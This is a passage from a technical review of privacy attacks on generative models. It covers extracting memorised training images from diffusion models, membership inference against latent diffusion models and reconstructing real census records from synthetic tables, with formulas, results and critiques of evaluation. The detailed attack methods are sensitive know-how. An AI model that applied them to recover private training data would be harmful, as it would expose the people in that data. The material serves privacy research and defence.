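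Training such a classifier for Stable Diffusion would take a lot of computation, so the attacker instead uses LoRA to make the model accept a cluster as its prompt. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The hope is that near-copies of memorised images form tight clusters. Chen and colleagues support this with a theorem that conditioning on any label that divides up the dataset increases memorisation. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, which measures memorisation by how closely a model's distribution fits the training records and assumes that the guided model has learned the true distribution for its label. By this measure, a model that had learned exactly what cats look like, without storing any photograph, would count as memorising more than a general model because it would fit cat photographs better.

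They report the number of distinct training images matched as a percentage of the images generated. The table converts these percentages into approximate counts for their strictest category of match, which requires an SSCD similarity of at least 0.6 out of 1 for every dataset except CIFAR-10.

| Target model | Images generated | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | SIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 42 | 64 | 76 |
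| CelebA-HQ-FI faces | 51,200 | 20 | 42 | 76 |
| CelebA-25000 faces | 50,000 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| All CelebA faces | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 2,560 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512,000 | 0 | 15 | 31 |

SIDE did best on every model, though it led by only a single image in two of the rows. On Stable Diffusion, half a million unguided samples produced no matches, which shows how hard the problem is. Chen and colleagues checked those samples only against images that other researchers already knew the model had memorised, so the attack may have recovered others that they could not count.

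They write that their attack on models without labels can even beat attacks on models with labels. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the stronger baseline doesn't use the captions of training images, which the 2023 attack depended on. They describe that baseline as guidance by an ordinary classifier, trained without noisy images.

The strength of the guidance matters, as in the example with 0 and 1. When the researchers raised λ from 0 to 50, the share of copies first rose and then fell. They suggest that strong guidance produces images that suit the classifier but no longer look like the data.

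Chen and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker knows no training captions and can only submit prompts to a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. A program repeatedly generated new prompts from those whose images best matched a chosen cluster. After 40,000 queries, the rate of distinct close matches was 0.01%, or about four images if the rate is per query.

### Adding and removing noise thousands of times

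In Sharma and Martiniani's cyclic denoising, each cycle partially noises an image and uses the model to remove the noise, and the result becomes the input to the next cycle. A typical run has 10,000 cycles. The method requires neither a classifier nor the model's gradients. It resembles the loop through an autoencoder, except that it is random and has an adjustable noise level γ. The image does not change at γ = 0, while at γ = 1 noise replaces almost all of it, so each cycle produces a nearly independent sample.

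Between these extremes, a run can stay at a memorised image for a long time. Suppose again that the training set consists of 0 and 1, and that denoising returns whichever is more likely to have produced the noisy input. A run that starts at 0 moves to 1 only when the noise exceeds 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, this happens in 2.3% of cycles, so the run stays at 0 for about 44 cycles on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1 it would stay for more than three million cycles, and with a standard deviation of 1 for about three.

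If the training set contains 100 copies of 0, an input at noise 0.25 must exceed about 0.79 before 1 becomes the more likely source. The average stay at 0 rises from 44 cycles to about 1,200, while the average stay at 1 falls to about five. The right noise level can therefore make a run leave images with few copies quickly but stay at heavily duplicated ones.

A real model can also return new pictures. These tend to drift from one cycle to the next, because many similar pictures are about equally plausible after noise is added. Sharma and Martiniani measure the cosine similarity between the results of successive cycles and inspect the images for which it stays close to 1.

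They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an empty prompt, starting from photographs, images the model had generated and pure noise. For γ between 0.1 and 0.4, runs ended in plain colours, simple shapes or moving stripes, so a stable image is not always a training image. Moderate noise led to company logos and the placeholders that websites show when a picture is missing. Higher levels led to product photographs, such as a backpack and a golf bag, and to furnished rooms. The same images appeared from different starting points at similar noise levels.

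One run at γ = 0.86 produced images of a room with a yellow chair for over 2,000 cycles, and later produced images of a room with a white sofa. Online shops use both rooms as templates and paste different artworks onto the walls. The furniture in each room stayed the same while details such as the artwork kept changing, so the model seems to have memorised the template rather than any one version of the picture.

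Sharma and Martiniani also tested a public model trained on CIFAR-10. At γ = 0.39, one run settled on a car, then on its mirror image, and eventually left both. They attribute the pair to training on horizontally flipped copies. All 50 CIFAR-10 runs at each noise level started from training images, which an attacker would not have. This run, however, moved away from its starting image before it reached the car.

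### Confirming a match without the training set

For Stable Diffusion, Sharma and Martiniani found close matches on the web through reverse image search. A match does not prove that an image was in the training set, but the training images came from the web, and a model is very unlikely to reproduce a particular product photograph without having seen it. The evidence is stronger for the two rooms, because Somepalli and colleagues had already traced them to duplicated training images. For CIFAR-10, Sharma and Martiniani compared their results with training images that Carlini and colleagues had extracted from other models.

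These checks work for public images, but a reverse image search would not find a private medical scan, so the attacker would have to rely on the image's stability alone.

The researchers tested that signal with prompts. With the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", all five runs reached her portrait, and four kept producing it for another 1,000 cycles after the researchers removed the prompt. With "Abbey Road album cover", a prompt they had guessed, the runs produced varying pictures of a zebra crossing, and all five drifted away within a few cycles after the prompt was removed.

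However, two other prompts led to images known to be memorised, and none of the five runs for either prompt stayed on the image for 1,000 cycles after the prompt was removed. A search without captions may miss an image that depends this heavily on its caption, so a model can pass this test and still leak the image when someone supplies the right caption.

Sharma and Martiniani list 11 web matches as examples and write that they found more, but they do not give a total. At each noise level they ran 30 starting images for 10,000 cycles, which produced 300,000 denoised images. Successive images are so alike that these are not comparable with 300,000 independent samples. The whole project took under 1,000 hours on a single GPU. An attacker needs control over the noising and denoising steps, which a service that returns only finished images does not provide.

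### Steering with a membership test

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, steer towards whatever a membership test recognises as training data. Their test, which comes from earlier work by Kong and colleagues, has the model predict the noise in a clean picture $x$, adds that predicted noise to the picture, and has the model predict the noise again. The score is the difference between the two predictions:

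$$R_t(x)=\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x,0)-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x,0),\,t\right)\right\|.$$

Here, $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture remains at noise level $t$. The difference tends to be smaller for training pictures. An ordinary test would flag every picture with a score below some threshold τ, but a yes-or-no answer gives a search no direction to follow. Mei and colleagues replace it with a smooth score between 0 and 1,

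$$P_{\text{mem}}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(R_t(x)-\tau)/\varphi}},$$

where a smaller φ makes the change from 0 to 1 more abrupt.

Partway through generation there is only a noisy picture $x_t$, so they estimate the finished picture $\hat x_0$ by removing all the predicted noise in one step. They then change the noise prediction to

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log P_{\text{mem}}(\hat x_0).$$

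The new prediction is the model's prediction minus $s$ times a correction, which points in the direction that makes the finished picture look more like a member. Generation removes the predicted noise, so subtracting the correction from the prediction moves the picture in that direction.

The membership test needs no training of its own, and a better test makes the attack more effective. On CIFAR-10, Mei and colleagues tried three tests, which identified 7%, 9% and 25% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Using these tests to steer generation recovered 33, 70 and 141 distinct training images, respectively.

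### False positives and altered copies

A search guided by a score can raise it without finding what the score is meant to detect. For example, a faint pattern of pixels may make the two noise predictions agree even though the image resembles no training image. Mei and colleagues obtained many such images, recognisable by their poor detail.

They therefore compute the correction for four altered copies of the estimated picture and average the results. One copy is recoloured, one is resized, one is shifted, and one has a piece missing. Suppose a faint pattern raises the membership score by 3 on one copy, lowers it by 2 on another and by 1 on a third, and has no effect on the fourth. Its average effect is zero, so it drops out of the averaged correction. If making the picture more like a training image raises the score by 1 on every copy, the average effect is 1, so that change remains.

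On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered 18 distinct training images without alterations, 58 with one kind of alteration, 57 with two and 141 with all four. The averaging clearly helps, though the uneven increase suggests that some alterations or combinations help much more than others.

The researchers save time by steering only during the middle of generation. They also make four copies of each half-finished image and finish each copy with different noise, so they run the first half only once for every four images.

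### What MGE recovered

Mei and colleagues compared their attack with plain sampling, as in the 2023 work. One baseline adds fresh noise at every step, and the other, which is faster, adds none.

| Target model | Images generated | MGE | Plain sampling, fresh noise | Plain sampling, no fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 131,072 | 141 | 55 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 131,072 | 358 | 129 | 52 |
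| Tiny-ImageNet | 131,072 | 163 | 41 | 24 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 250,000 | 27 | 7 | 5 |

CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are also collections of small labelled photographs. For the first three models, a match needed a normalised distance below 0.9 to a training picture, and the researchers also checked it by eye. Carlini and colleagues used the same distance, in which a score of 0.9 means that the nearest training picture is 45% as far from the generated picture as the nearest 50 are on average.

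The attack recovered between 2.6 and 4 times as many images as the better baseline. For Stable Diffusion, however, Mei and colleagues generated 500 images from each of the captions of 500 heavily duplicated training images, so that result does not count as extraction without captions.

The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on precise settings. The attack recovered 141 images with a guidance strength of 70, but 70 images with a strength of 60 and 58 images with a strength of 80. Splitting each picture into two copies instead of four recovered 60 images, and splitting it into eight recovered 65. The peak is unlikely to be luck, because three runs on CIFAR-100 each recovered between 346 and 358 images. An attacker without the training set could not find the best settings by counting real copies, and slightly different settings would do little better than the baseline's 55 images. However, the same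 settings worked well on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so they may also work on similar models.

When Mei and colleagues made the guidance more accurate by estimating the finished picture in several steps instead of one, the attack performed worse. It recovered only 15 to 18 distinct memorised images and nearly 14,000 duplicates of them.

An attacker would still have to pick out the copies. Mei and colleagues counted them by comparing the samples with the training set, which an attacker would not have. A membership test would again produce false positives, especially as the attack has already pushed every sample to score well on that test. Looking for repeated images may work better, since the CIFAR-10 samples included 1,094 duplicates of recovered images, but they did not test this.

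The attack normally uses the model's weights to compute gradients. A version that instead estimates the gradients by comparing scores for slightly changed images recovered 118 images, compared with 141 for the normal attack. This version still needs the model's noise predictions, so it would not work through an ordinary image-generation service.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

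People often fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a few pictures of an object or by one artist and publish the result. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, recover those pictures with a method called FineXtract. It takes the noise predictions of the original model, $\epsilon_\theta$, and the fine-tuned one, $\epsilon_{\theta'}$, and exaggerates the difference:

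$$\epsilon_q=\epsilon_{\theta'}+(w-1)(\epsilon_{\theta'}-\epsilon_\theta).$$

If the original model predicts 0.40 for a pixel and the fine-tuned model predicts 0.30, then with $w=3$ the result is 0.10. This exaggerated prediction points more strongly towards the fine-tuning images. FineXtract then groups similar outputs and keeps the most central image of each group, so it chooses its candidates without seeing the training set.

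By default, the attacker also knows the fine-tuning caption, and the main experiments use a version of the formula that includes it. Wu and colleagues show that an attacker without the caption can partly recover it from the weights.

They fine-tuned each model on four to six pictures of an object or ten pictures by an artist, then generated 50 images for every training picture. When they fine-tuned most of the model's weights, the attack recovered 25% of the object pictures and 6% of the artists' pictures with an SSCD similarity above 0.7. With LoRA, it recovered 4% and 1%. Their headline figure of about 20% uses a looser threshold of 0.6.

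The attack also worked on ten fine-tuned models that other people had published. At the stricter threshold, it recovered 13% of the training images from fully fine-tuned models and 2% from those fine-tuned with LoRA. Distorting the images during fine-tuning reduced the leakage considerably but left the models' output largely unusable.

### Comparing the yields

| Method | What the attacker needs | What steers the search | Distinct images recovered |
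|---|---|---|---|
| SIDE | Weights | Clusters of the model's own samples | About 31 in 512,000 samples from Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Cyclic denoising | Control over noising and denoising | Repeated cycles at a chosen noise level | No total reported |
| MGE | Weights, plus captions for Stable Diffusion | A membership test | 141 in 131,072 samples from a CIFAR-10 model |
| FineXtract | Weights before and after fine-tuning, usually the caption | The difference between the two models | One in 200 samples for objects, with full fine-tuning |

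The table cannot be used to rank the methods because they attack different models and use different definitions of a match. On CIFAR-10, the figures in the SIDE paper work out to one distinct image per 130 samples. When Mei and colleagues reran SIDE under their own rules, they got 96 images from 131,072 samples, or about one per 1,400. The two papers' results for plain sampling also differ tenfold, so a faulty rerun of SIDE cannot explain most of the gap.

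Different rules for counting a match probably explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues define their strictest category for CIFAR-10 as a normalised distance between 1.35 and 1.4. Taken literally, this excludes exact copies, so they presumably mean anything below 1.4. That threshold is far looser than 0.9, because it allows the nearest training picture to be up to 70% as far away as the average of the nearest 50.

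The extraction rate also depends on the number of samples. An image that the model copies once in 1,000 samples will almost certainly appear in the first 10,000, and later copies add nothing to the count. MGE recovered one distinct CIFAR-10 image per 630 samples in a run of 16,384, but one per 930 in a run of 131,072.

None of the four papers tested a current large image model. Three tested nothing beyond Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Wu and colleagues included Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model from 2023, but they extracted only the pictures they had used to fine-tune it. None of the papers tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates from its training data, so it is unclear how well these attacks work on a model of that size without duplicated training images.

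## How the decoder shapes leakage in latent diffusion models

Stable Diffusion learns from latent codes, but most attacks on it treat the codes as small images and ignore the decoder that turns them into full-size ones. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, found that the decoder helps predict which training records a latent diffusion model leaks. Membership tests worked best on records whose codes lie where the decoder stretches the latent space most. They also worked better when the attacker ignored code coordinates that hardly affect the decoded image.

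Despite the word "inversion" in the title, these are membership inference attacks, and none of the experiments reconstructs an image.

### A membership test that needs one query

The researchers mainly used SimA, the test that Rao and colleagues had introduced two months earlier. SimA gives the diffusion model a clean record $x$, tells the model to treat it as a noisy one from step $t$, and measures the size of the noise that the model predicts:

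$$A(x,t)=\|\epsilon_\theta(x,t)\|_4=\Big(\sum_i|\epsilon_\theta(x,t)_i|^4\Big)^{1/4}.$$

A low score suggests that the picture was in the training set. The fourth power gives most of the weight to the largest predictions. For a latent diffusion model, $x$ is the latent code of the picture, so the attacker needs the encoder as well as the noise predictions.

For the ideal denoiser, the predicted noise is the difference between $x$ and the weighted average of the training records, divided by the noise level σ. Suppose again that the training records are 0 and 1, and that σ is 0.2. For the member 0, the average is almost exactly 0, so the predicted noise is close to zero. For the non-member 0.3, the average is 0.007, so the predicted noise is $(0.3-0.007)/0.2\approx1.47$.

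The test can fail at other noise levels. At σ = 1 the denoiser mixes both training records, and the predicted noise has size 0.38 for the member and 0.15 for the non-member, so the test gets them the wrong way round. At very low noise, a real network has been trained on almost no examples from the gaps between training records, so its predictions there are unreliable. Rao and colleagues separated members from non-members most clearly between about steps 10 and 300 of 1,000.

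SimA also has a blind spot, which Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, trace to the ideal denoiser. The non-member 0.5 lies halfway between the two training records. Their average is exactly 0.5, so the denoiser predicts no noise and SimA flags 0.5 as a member. Do and Alabi split the denoiser's error into two parts. If $w_i$ are the denoiser's weights, scaled to add up to 1, and $m$ is the weighted average of the training records $y_i$, then

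$$\sum_i w_i\|y_i-x\|^2=\|m-x\|^2+\sum_i w_i\|y_i-m\|^2.$$

SimA measures only the first part. The second, which Do and Alabi call crowding, is large when the training records that contribute to the average are far apart. For 0.5, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.25, while for the member 0, both are almost zero. Their attack uses both parts. On CIFAR-10, at a 1% false-positive rate, it identified up to three times as many members as earlier attacks. They tested it only on models that work directly on pixels.

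### How much the decoder stretches a code

Let the decoder $D$ turn a code $z$ of $k$ numbers into a picture of $d$ numbers. Its Jacobian $J$ at $z$ has one row for each number in the picture and one column for each coordinate of the code. If the code moves by a small step $v$, the picture moves by $Jv$, and the squared length of that movement is $v^TGv$, where

$$G=J^TJ.$$

The table $G$, called the pullback metric, converts small distances between codes into distances between pictures. The distortion, $\sqrt{\det G}$, is the factor by which the decoder stretches a small volume around $z$. The influence of coordinate $i$ is the diagonal entry $G_{ii}$, the squared size of the change in the picture per unit change in that coordinate.

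Suppose both the code and the picture have two numbers and

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The influences are 9 and 0.25, so a step in the first coordinate moves the picture six times as far as the same step in the second. The distortion is $\sqrt{9\times0.25}=1.5$, so a tiny square of codes with sides of 0.01 becomes a rectangle of 0.03 by 0.005, which has 1.5 times the area.

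A high influence does not always add to the distortion. If the top right entry of $J$ were 3 instead of 0, the influences would be 9 and 9.25, but the distortion would still be 1.5, because both coordinates would change the picture a lot but in nearly the same way.

In the researchers' ImageNet model, a code has 4,096 numbers and a picture has 196,608, so the full Jacobian would have about 800 million entries. They estimated both quantities without computing the full matrix. They estimated the distortion by summing the logarithms of the 20 largest stretching factors, so it covers only the most stretched directions, not the total change in volume.

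To estimate the influences, they drew a list $v$ of $d$ random numbers from the standard normal distribution, computed $J^Tv$, squared each entry and averaged over many draws. In the example, the influences are the averages of $(3v_1)^2$ and $(0.5v_2)^2$, which are 9 and 0.25. Each draw takes one backward pass through the decoder, so the attacker needs the decoder's weights, which are public for Stable Diffusion. The influences measure how much each coordinate changes the picture, but they don't identify what changes, whereas the interpretable directions of Shen and colleagues do.

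### Records in stretched regions are easier to identify

The researchers tested six datasets. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, they trained a VAE and then a diffusion model on its latent codes, using 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 30,000 from CelebA. For ImageNet, they took a public autoencoder of the kind Stable Diffusion uses and trained only the diffusion model, on 50,000 pictures according to the training description or 100,000 according to a table in the appendix. For the other three, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 416 pictures of Pokémon, 2,500 photographs from COCO and 10,000 from Flickr. They held back about as many pictures as they trained on.

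On the first three datasets, they ranked members and non-members together by distortion, divided them into quarters and ran SimA on each quarter. The AUC was generally higher in quarters with more distortion. For comparison, they drew random groups of members and non-members ten times.

The difference was large on CIFAR-10, where distortion varies a lot from picture to picture, and small on CelebA, where the decoder stretches space by nearly the same amount around every face. On ImageNet, the order of the quarters matched that of the other datasets only after about step 70. The researchers discount the earlier steps because SimA is unreliable at low noise. This is reasonable, but an attacker who cannot check results against known members would have to guess where the reliable steps begin.

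It is odd that the decoder should matter at all. The autoencoder is already frozen when the diffusion model starts to train, and the diffusion model sees the codes only as lists of numbers. The researchers attribute the effect to how the autoencoder rearranges the data. The density of the pictures, $p(x)$, and that of their codes, $p(z)$, are related by

$$\log p(x)=\log p(z)-\tfrac12\log\det G.$$

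With a distortion of 1.5, the decoder spreads the same records over 1.5 times the area, so their density falls by a third.

Visual complexity may explain both the distortion and the leakage. The correlation between a picture's distortion and its amount of fine detail was 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on ImageNet, but −0.29 on CelebA. A complex picture probably has few close neighbours in the training set, which would make it easier to memorise and easier to recognise as a member, regardless of the decoder.

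A high AUC also does not prove that the model memorised those records more strongly. The model may predict little noise in a plain picture whether or not the picture was in the training set. Chen and colleagues addressed this problem by calibrating their attack on GANs. Retraining without particular records, as van den Burg and Williams did with VAEs, would measure memorisation more directly.

### Dropping the least influential coordinates

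SimA combines the predicted noise in every coordinate of a code. Dropping the 40% of coordinates with the least influence before combining the rest improved it. In the two-number example, suppose the model predicts noise of (0.2, 1.0) for a member and (0.8, 0.5) for a non-member. SimA's scores are 1.00 and 0.83, which wrongly makes the non-member look more like a member. Without the second coordinate, whose influence is only 0.25, the scores are 0.2 and 0.8, and the member correctly has the lower score.

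The table gives SimA's results with all coordinates, after dropping 40% at random, and after dropping the 40% with the least influence.

| Dataset | AUC, all | AUC, random drop | AUC, least influential dropped | TPR at 1% FPR, all | TPR at 1% FPR, random drop | TPR at 1% FPR, least influential dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 | 0.864 | 0.913 | 19.9% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| CelebA | 0.847 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 11.1% | 10.2% | 17.0% |
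| ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.726 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| Pokémon | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.948 | 20.4% | 18.0% | 52.0% |
| COCO | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.969 | 29.8% | 28.1% | 49.4% |
| Flickr | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.736 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Dropping coordinates at random never raised the AUC, so the improvement depends on which coordinates the attacker drops. Dropping the least influential ones also helped three other attacks, Loss, SecMI and PIA, on all six datasets. Loss adds noise to the code and measures the error in the model's prediction of that noise. SecMI is the attack of Duan and colleagues, and PIA is the test by Kong and colleagues that Mei and colleagues later used to steer image generation.

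The most striking result is the increase in SimA's true-positive rate on Pokémon from 20.4% to 52.0%, but it rests on few pictures. With 417 non-members, a 1% false-positive rate allows only four mistakes, so a few pictures set the threshold. At that rate, SimA caught about 216 members instead of 85, yet its AUC rose by only 0.013. SecMI's true-positive rate on the same pictures rose only from 29.0% to 30.9%. COCO is better evidence because it has 2,500 non-members, and SecMI and PIA also improved there, by 11 and 18 percentage points.

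All these figures somewhat overstate how well a real attacker would do, because the researchers report the best performance over steps 0 to 300 for each result, which they could identify only because they knew which samples were members.

A separate test on ImageNet varied the share of coordinates dropped. SimA had an AUC of 0.66 using only the most influential 10% of coordinates and 0.55 using only the least influential 10%. The AUC was highest with 40% dropped, and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate was highest, at 9.0%, with 70% dropped.

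One plausible explanation is that the autoencoder stores little information in latent coordinates that hardly affect the picture. Because these coordinates contribute little to reconstruction, a VAE's KL penalty would push them towards pure noise, leaving the diffusion model little about the record to memorise there. The KL penalty cannot fully explain the result, though, because the method also worked with VQ-GAN, an autoencoder that limits codes to a fixed list of values and doesn't use a KL penalty. With VQ-GAN, the method raised AUC by between 0.027 and 0.039.

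Dropping coordinates raised AUC more on CelebA than on CIFAR-10, although distortion barely varies between CelebA faces. Differences in distortion between the coordinates of one code can evidently matter even when differences between records do not.

A better membership test might also help an attacker extract images, as it did when Mei and colleagues used such tests to steer generation. Dropping the least influential coordinates raised PIA's true-positive rate on COCO from 25% to 43%, so it could also make PIA a better guide for extraction from latent models, though Rao, Qu and Moyer did not try this.

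### Raising β in the autoencoder

An owner can change the latent space before the diffusion model trains on it. In the SimA paper, Rao and colleagues trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β between 0 and 1. They froze each VAE, trained a diffusion model on its codes, and then attacked that model.

A small penalty made the attacks more successful than no penalty, but as β rose further, the AUC fell steadily. Image quality, measured by FID, hardly changed until β was much larger, so the owner could reduce leakage over a range of β values with little loss of quality.

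The fall is expected if codes that carry less information give the diffusion model less to memorise. The initial rise is harder to explain. Codes without any penalty may be so irregular that the diffusion model fits them less closely, but the experiment does not test this.

Adding a discriminator to the VAE's training, so that reconstructions also had to look real, reduced the leakage as well and improved the FID. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder was trained with a discriminator too, which may be one reason attacks on the original model work so poorly.

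These results come from one dataset of small images. Rao and colleagues trained the diffusion models for 2,048 passes over the data to make sure they leaked. They computed FID from only 1,000 generated images, which makes small differences in quality hard to detect. A lower AUC could also mean that the attacks work poorly on codes from a high-β autoencoder. Dropping uninfluential coordinates improved every attack, so the standard versions missed some of the leakage.

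### Does latent diffusion leak less than pixel diffusion?

Rao and colleagues first concluded that latent diffusion models leak much less than models that work on pixels. They attacked two public ImageNet models, one of each kind, using the same 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members. The SimA attack did well against the pixel model but barely beat guessing against the latent one. The table compares these results with SimA's results on the smaller models they attacked in their two papers.

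| Training data | Pixel AUC | Latent AUC | Pixel TPR at 1% FPR | Latent TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, public models | 0.90 | 0.56 | 21.7% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 25,000 pictures | 0.90 | 0.89 | 35.9% | 19.9% |
| CelebA, 30,000 pictures | 0.83 | 0.85 | 20.9% | 11.1% |

On the smaller datasets, the AUC was about the same for pixel and latent models, so working on latent codes alone does not protect the training data. However, at a 1% false-positive rate, SimA identified nearly twice as many training members of the pixel models as of the latent ones. Dropping uninfluential coordinates raises the detection rates for latent models to 24.6% and 17.0%, which closes part of that gap.

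In every row, the models differ in more than the use of an autoencoder. The two ImageNet models have different designs and training histories. The CelebA images were 32 pixels wide for the pixel model and 64 for the latent one, and the latent CIFAR-10 model was trained for unusually long. The autoencoder may still account for some of the difference on ImageNet. Rao and colleagues suggest that compression discards pixel-level detail that a pixel model could memorise.

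A weak test can also make a model look safer than it is. An August 2026 revision of the SimA paper added a version of the attack that averages over 30 noise draws. This version beat the other attacks in most experiments, particularly at a 1% false-positive rate. It uses 30 queries instead of one, so its results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

Some methods that work on pixel models do not work as well on latent ones. Other researchers had found that smoothing away fine detail before comparing images made it easier to identify a pixel model's training images. When Rao, Qu and Moyer tried this on Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on COCO, PIA's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.73.

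### The length of fine-tuning

The high AUCs on Pokémon and COCO come from fine-tuned models and depend heavily on how long the fine-tuning lasted. The SimA paper and the decoder paper both fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on these datasets with the same numbers of training images, but sometimes for different numbers of steps.

| Fine-tuning run | Steps per training picture | SimA's AUC |
|---|---|---|
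| Flickr, 200,000 steps | 20 | 0.63 in one paper, 0.70 in the other |
| COCO, 50,000 steps | 20 | 0.67 |
| Pokémon, 15,000 steps | 36 | 0.93 in both papers |
| COCO, 100,000 steps | 40 | 0.94 |

On COCO, doubling the number of training steps turned a weak attack into a strong one. Across datasets, attack strength also rose with the number of training steps per image, assuming batch sizes were similar in every run. The Flickr model probably leaked less because it was trained on each photograph fewer times, not because of the photographs themselves or the decoder.

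In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same version of Stable Diffusion on the same three datasets, but with their own training settings. The older attacks performed close to chance. PIA had an AUC of 0.55 on Pokémon and 0.50 on COCO, where Rao, Qu and Moyer had measured 0.95 and 0.93. SecMI reached no more than 0.56 on any dataset, although Duan and colleagues had reported in 2023 that it identified Stable Diffusion's training images with high confidence.

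Cha and colleagues' own attack, LoFIT, was far more successful on these models. It exploits the captions in Stable Diffusion's training data. The attacker adds known noise to a picture's latent code and has the model predict that noise twice, once with the picture's caption and once with a different one. The score depends on whether moving the first prediction slightly towards the second would reduce its error.

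Suppose the true noise in one coordinate is 0.5. For a non-member, the model might predict 0.7 with the picture's own caption and 0.6 with another, so moving the first prediction slightly towards the second reduces the error. For a member, it might predict 0.51 with the training caption and 0.7 with another, so the same move increases the error. LoFIT averages the effect of this move over many captions and noise draws. If the move does little to improve the prediction from the picture's own caption, the picture is probably a member.

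The attack reached AUCs of 0.94 on Flickr, 0.95 on COCO and 0.90 on Pokémon, and identified between 27% and 48% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The models had therefore retained a good deal of information about their training pictures that PIA and SecMI missed. The attack takes a lot of compute, up to 2,064 runs of the network per picture, and the attacker has to know the caption. It does not use the decoder, and Cha and colleagues did not test whether dropping uninfluential coordinates would improve it.

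### Stable Diffusion before fine-tuning

LoFIT did much worse against Stable Diffusion 1.5 without fine-tuning. Its AUC was only 0.60, though still the highest of the attacks Cha and colleagues tested, and it identified 10% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Fine-tuning trains a model on each of a few hundred or a few thousand pictures many times, far more often than the original training uses each picture in its vastly larger collection.

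The choice of non-members also makes results on the original model hard to interpret. When Rao and colleagues took non-members from another part of the web collection that supplied the training data, SimA had an AUC of 0.63, but the simple Loss attack had an AUC of 0.37. A score that far below 0.5 means the model handled the non-members better than the members, which memorisation would not cause. The two groups must have differed in some other way, despite the researchers' filtering. With COCO photographs as non-members, the AUC was 0.54 for SimA and 0.49 for Loss. Cha and colleagues matched members and non-members by how well each picture fits its caption, which removes one such difference.

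Even a reliable AUC near 0.6 would not rule out serious leaks, because it is measured over members drawn from the whole training set, and heavily duplicated pictures are a tiny part of it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can reproduce the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz almost exactly, but a few hundred such pictures among millions would barely change the AUC.

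## Reconstructing real records from released synthetic data

Most of the attacks on Stable Diffusion need its weights, its noise predictions or at least the ability to send it prompts. A hospital or statistics office can prevent such access by keeping its model private and publishing only generated records. Outsiders can then study patterns in the real data without seeing it, as long as the synthetic records don't reveal the real ones.

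### Filling in the missing columns

*Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) tests fourteen attacks on published synthetic tables. The attacker has the table and knows a few facts about a real person, such as age, sex, race, education, marital status and native country. The attacker then tries to work out all the person's other columns, such as occupation and income, by attribute inference.

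In the simplest attacks, the attacker trains a model on the synthetic table to predict income from the six known columns, then feeds in the real person's six values. The attacker repeats this for each hidden column. The model is often a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

The strongest attack on average, CoBP-RA, also uses the links between hidden columns. Suppose the random forest gives "nurse" and "mechanic" equal probability as someone's occupation, but gives a fairly high probability that the person works for the government. If most government employees among the synthetic records most similar to this person's are nurses, the attack shifts its prediction towards "nurse".

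The study grew out of an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which some teams attack data that others have tried to protect. The data came from the 1940 census in Arizona, and attackers knew seven of the 25 columns for each person. Golob and colleagues came first in 2025. They then added four more datasets and more ways of producing the released table, bringing the total number of methods to thirteen.

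They kept the NIST scoring rule, which gives little credit for guessing the commonest value. If 90 of 100 people have a low income and ten have a high one, always answering "low" is right 90% of the time. The NIST rule works out the success rate for each value separately and averages them. For a column with $C$ possible values, the score is

$$R=\frac{100}{C}\sum_v\frac{\text{correct guesses for people with value }v}{\text{number of people with value }v}.$$

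An attack that always answers "low" is right for everyone with a low income and wrong for everyone with a high one, so it scores 50, while a perfect attack scores 100.

### The generator mattered more than the attack

The main test used 10,000 records from a 1994 US census extract, with six known columns and nine hidden ones. Always guessing the most common value scored about 10.5.

| How the owner produced the table | Random forest | CoBP-RA |
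|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| TabDDPM, a diffusion model | 38.9 | 40.4 |
| Synthpop, which generates one column at a time | 28.8 | 30.7 |
| Rank swapping | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| TVAE, a VAE | 24.1 | 27.6 |
| CTGAN, a GAN | 21.2 | 24.9 |
| MST, ε = 1000 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 22.1 | 23.5 |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |

Cell suppression deletes records with rare combinations of values and publishes the rest unchanged. Rank swapping exchanges some numbers between real records. MST instead counts how often pairs of values occur together, adds noise to the counts for differential privacy, and draws new records from a model fitted to the noisy counts.

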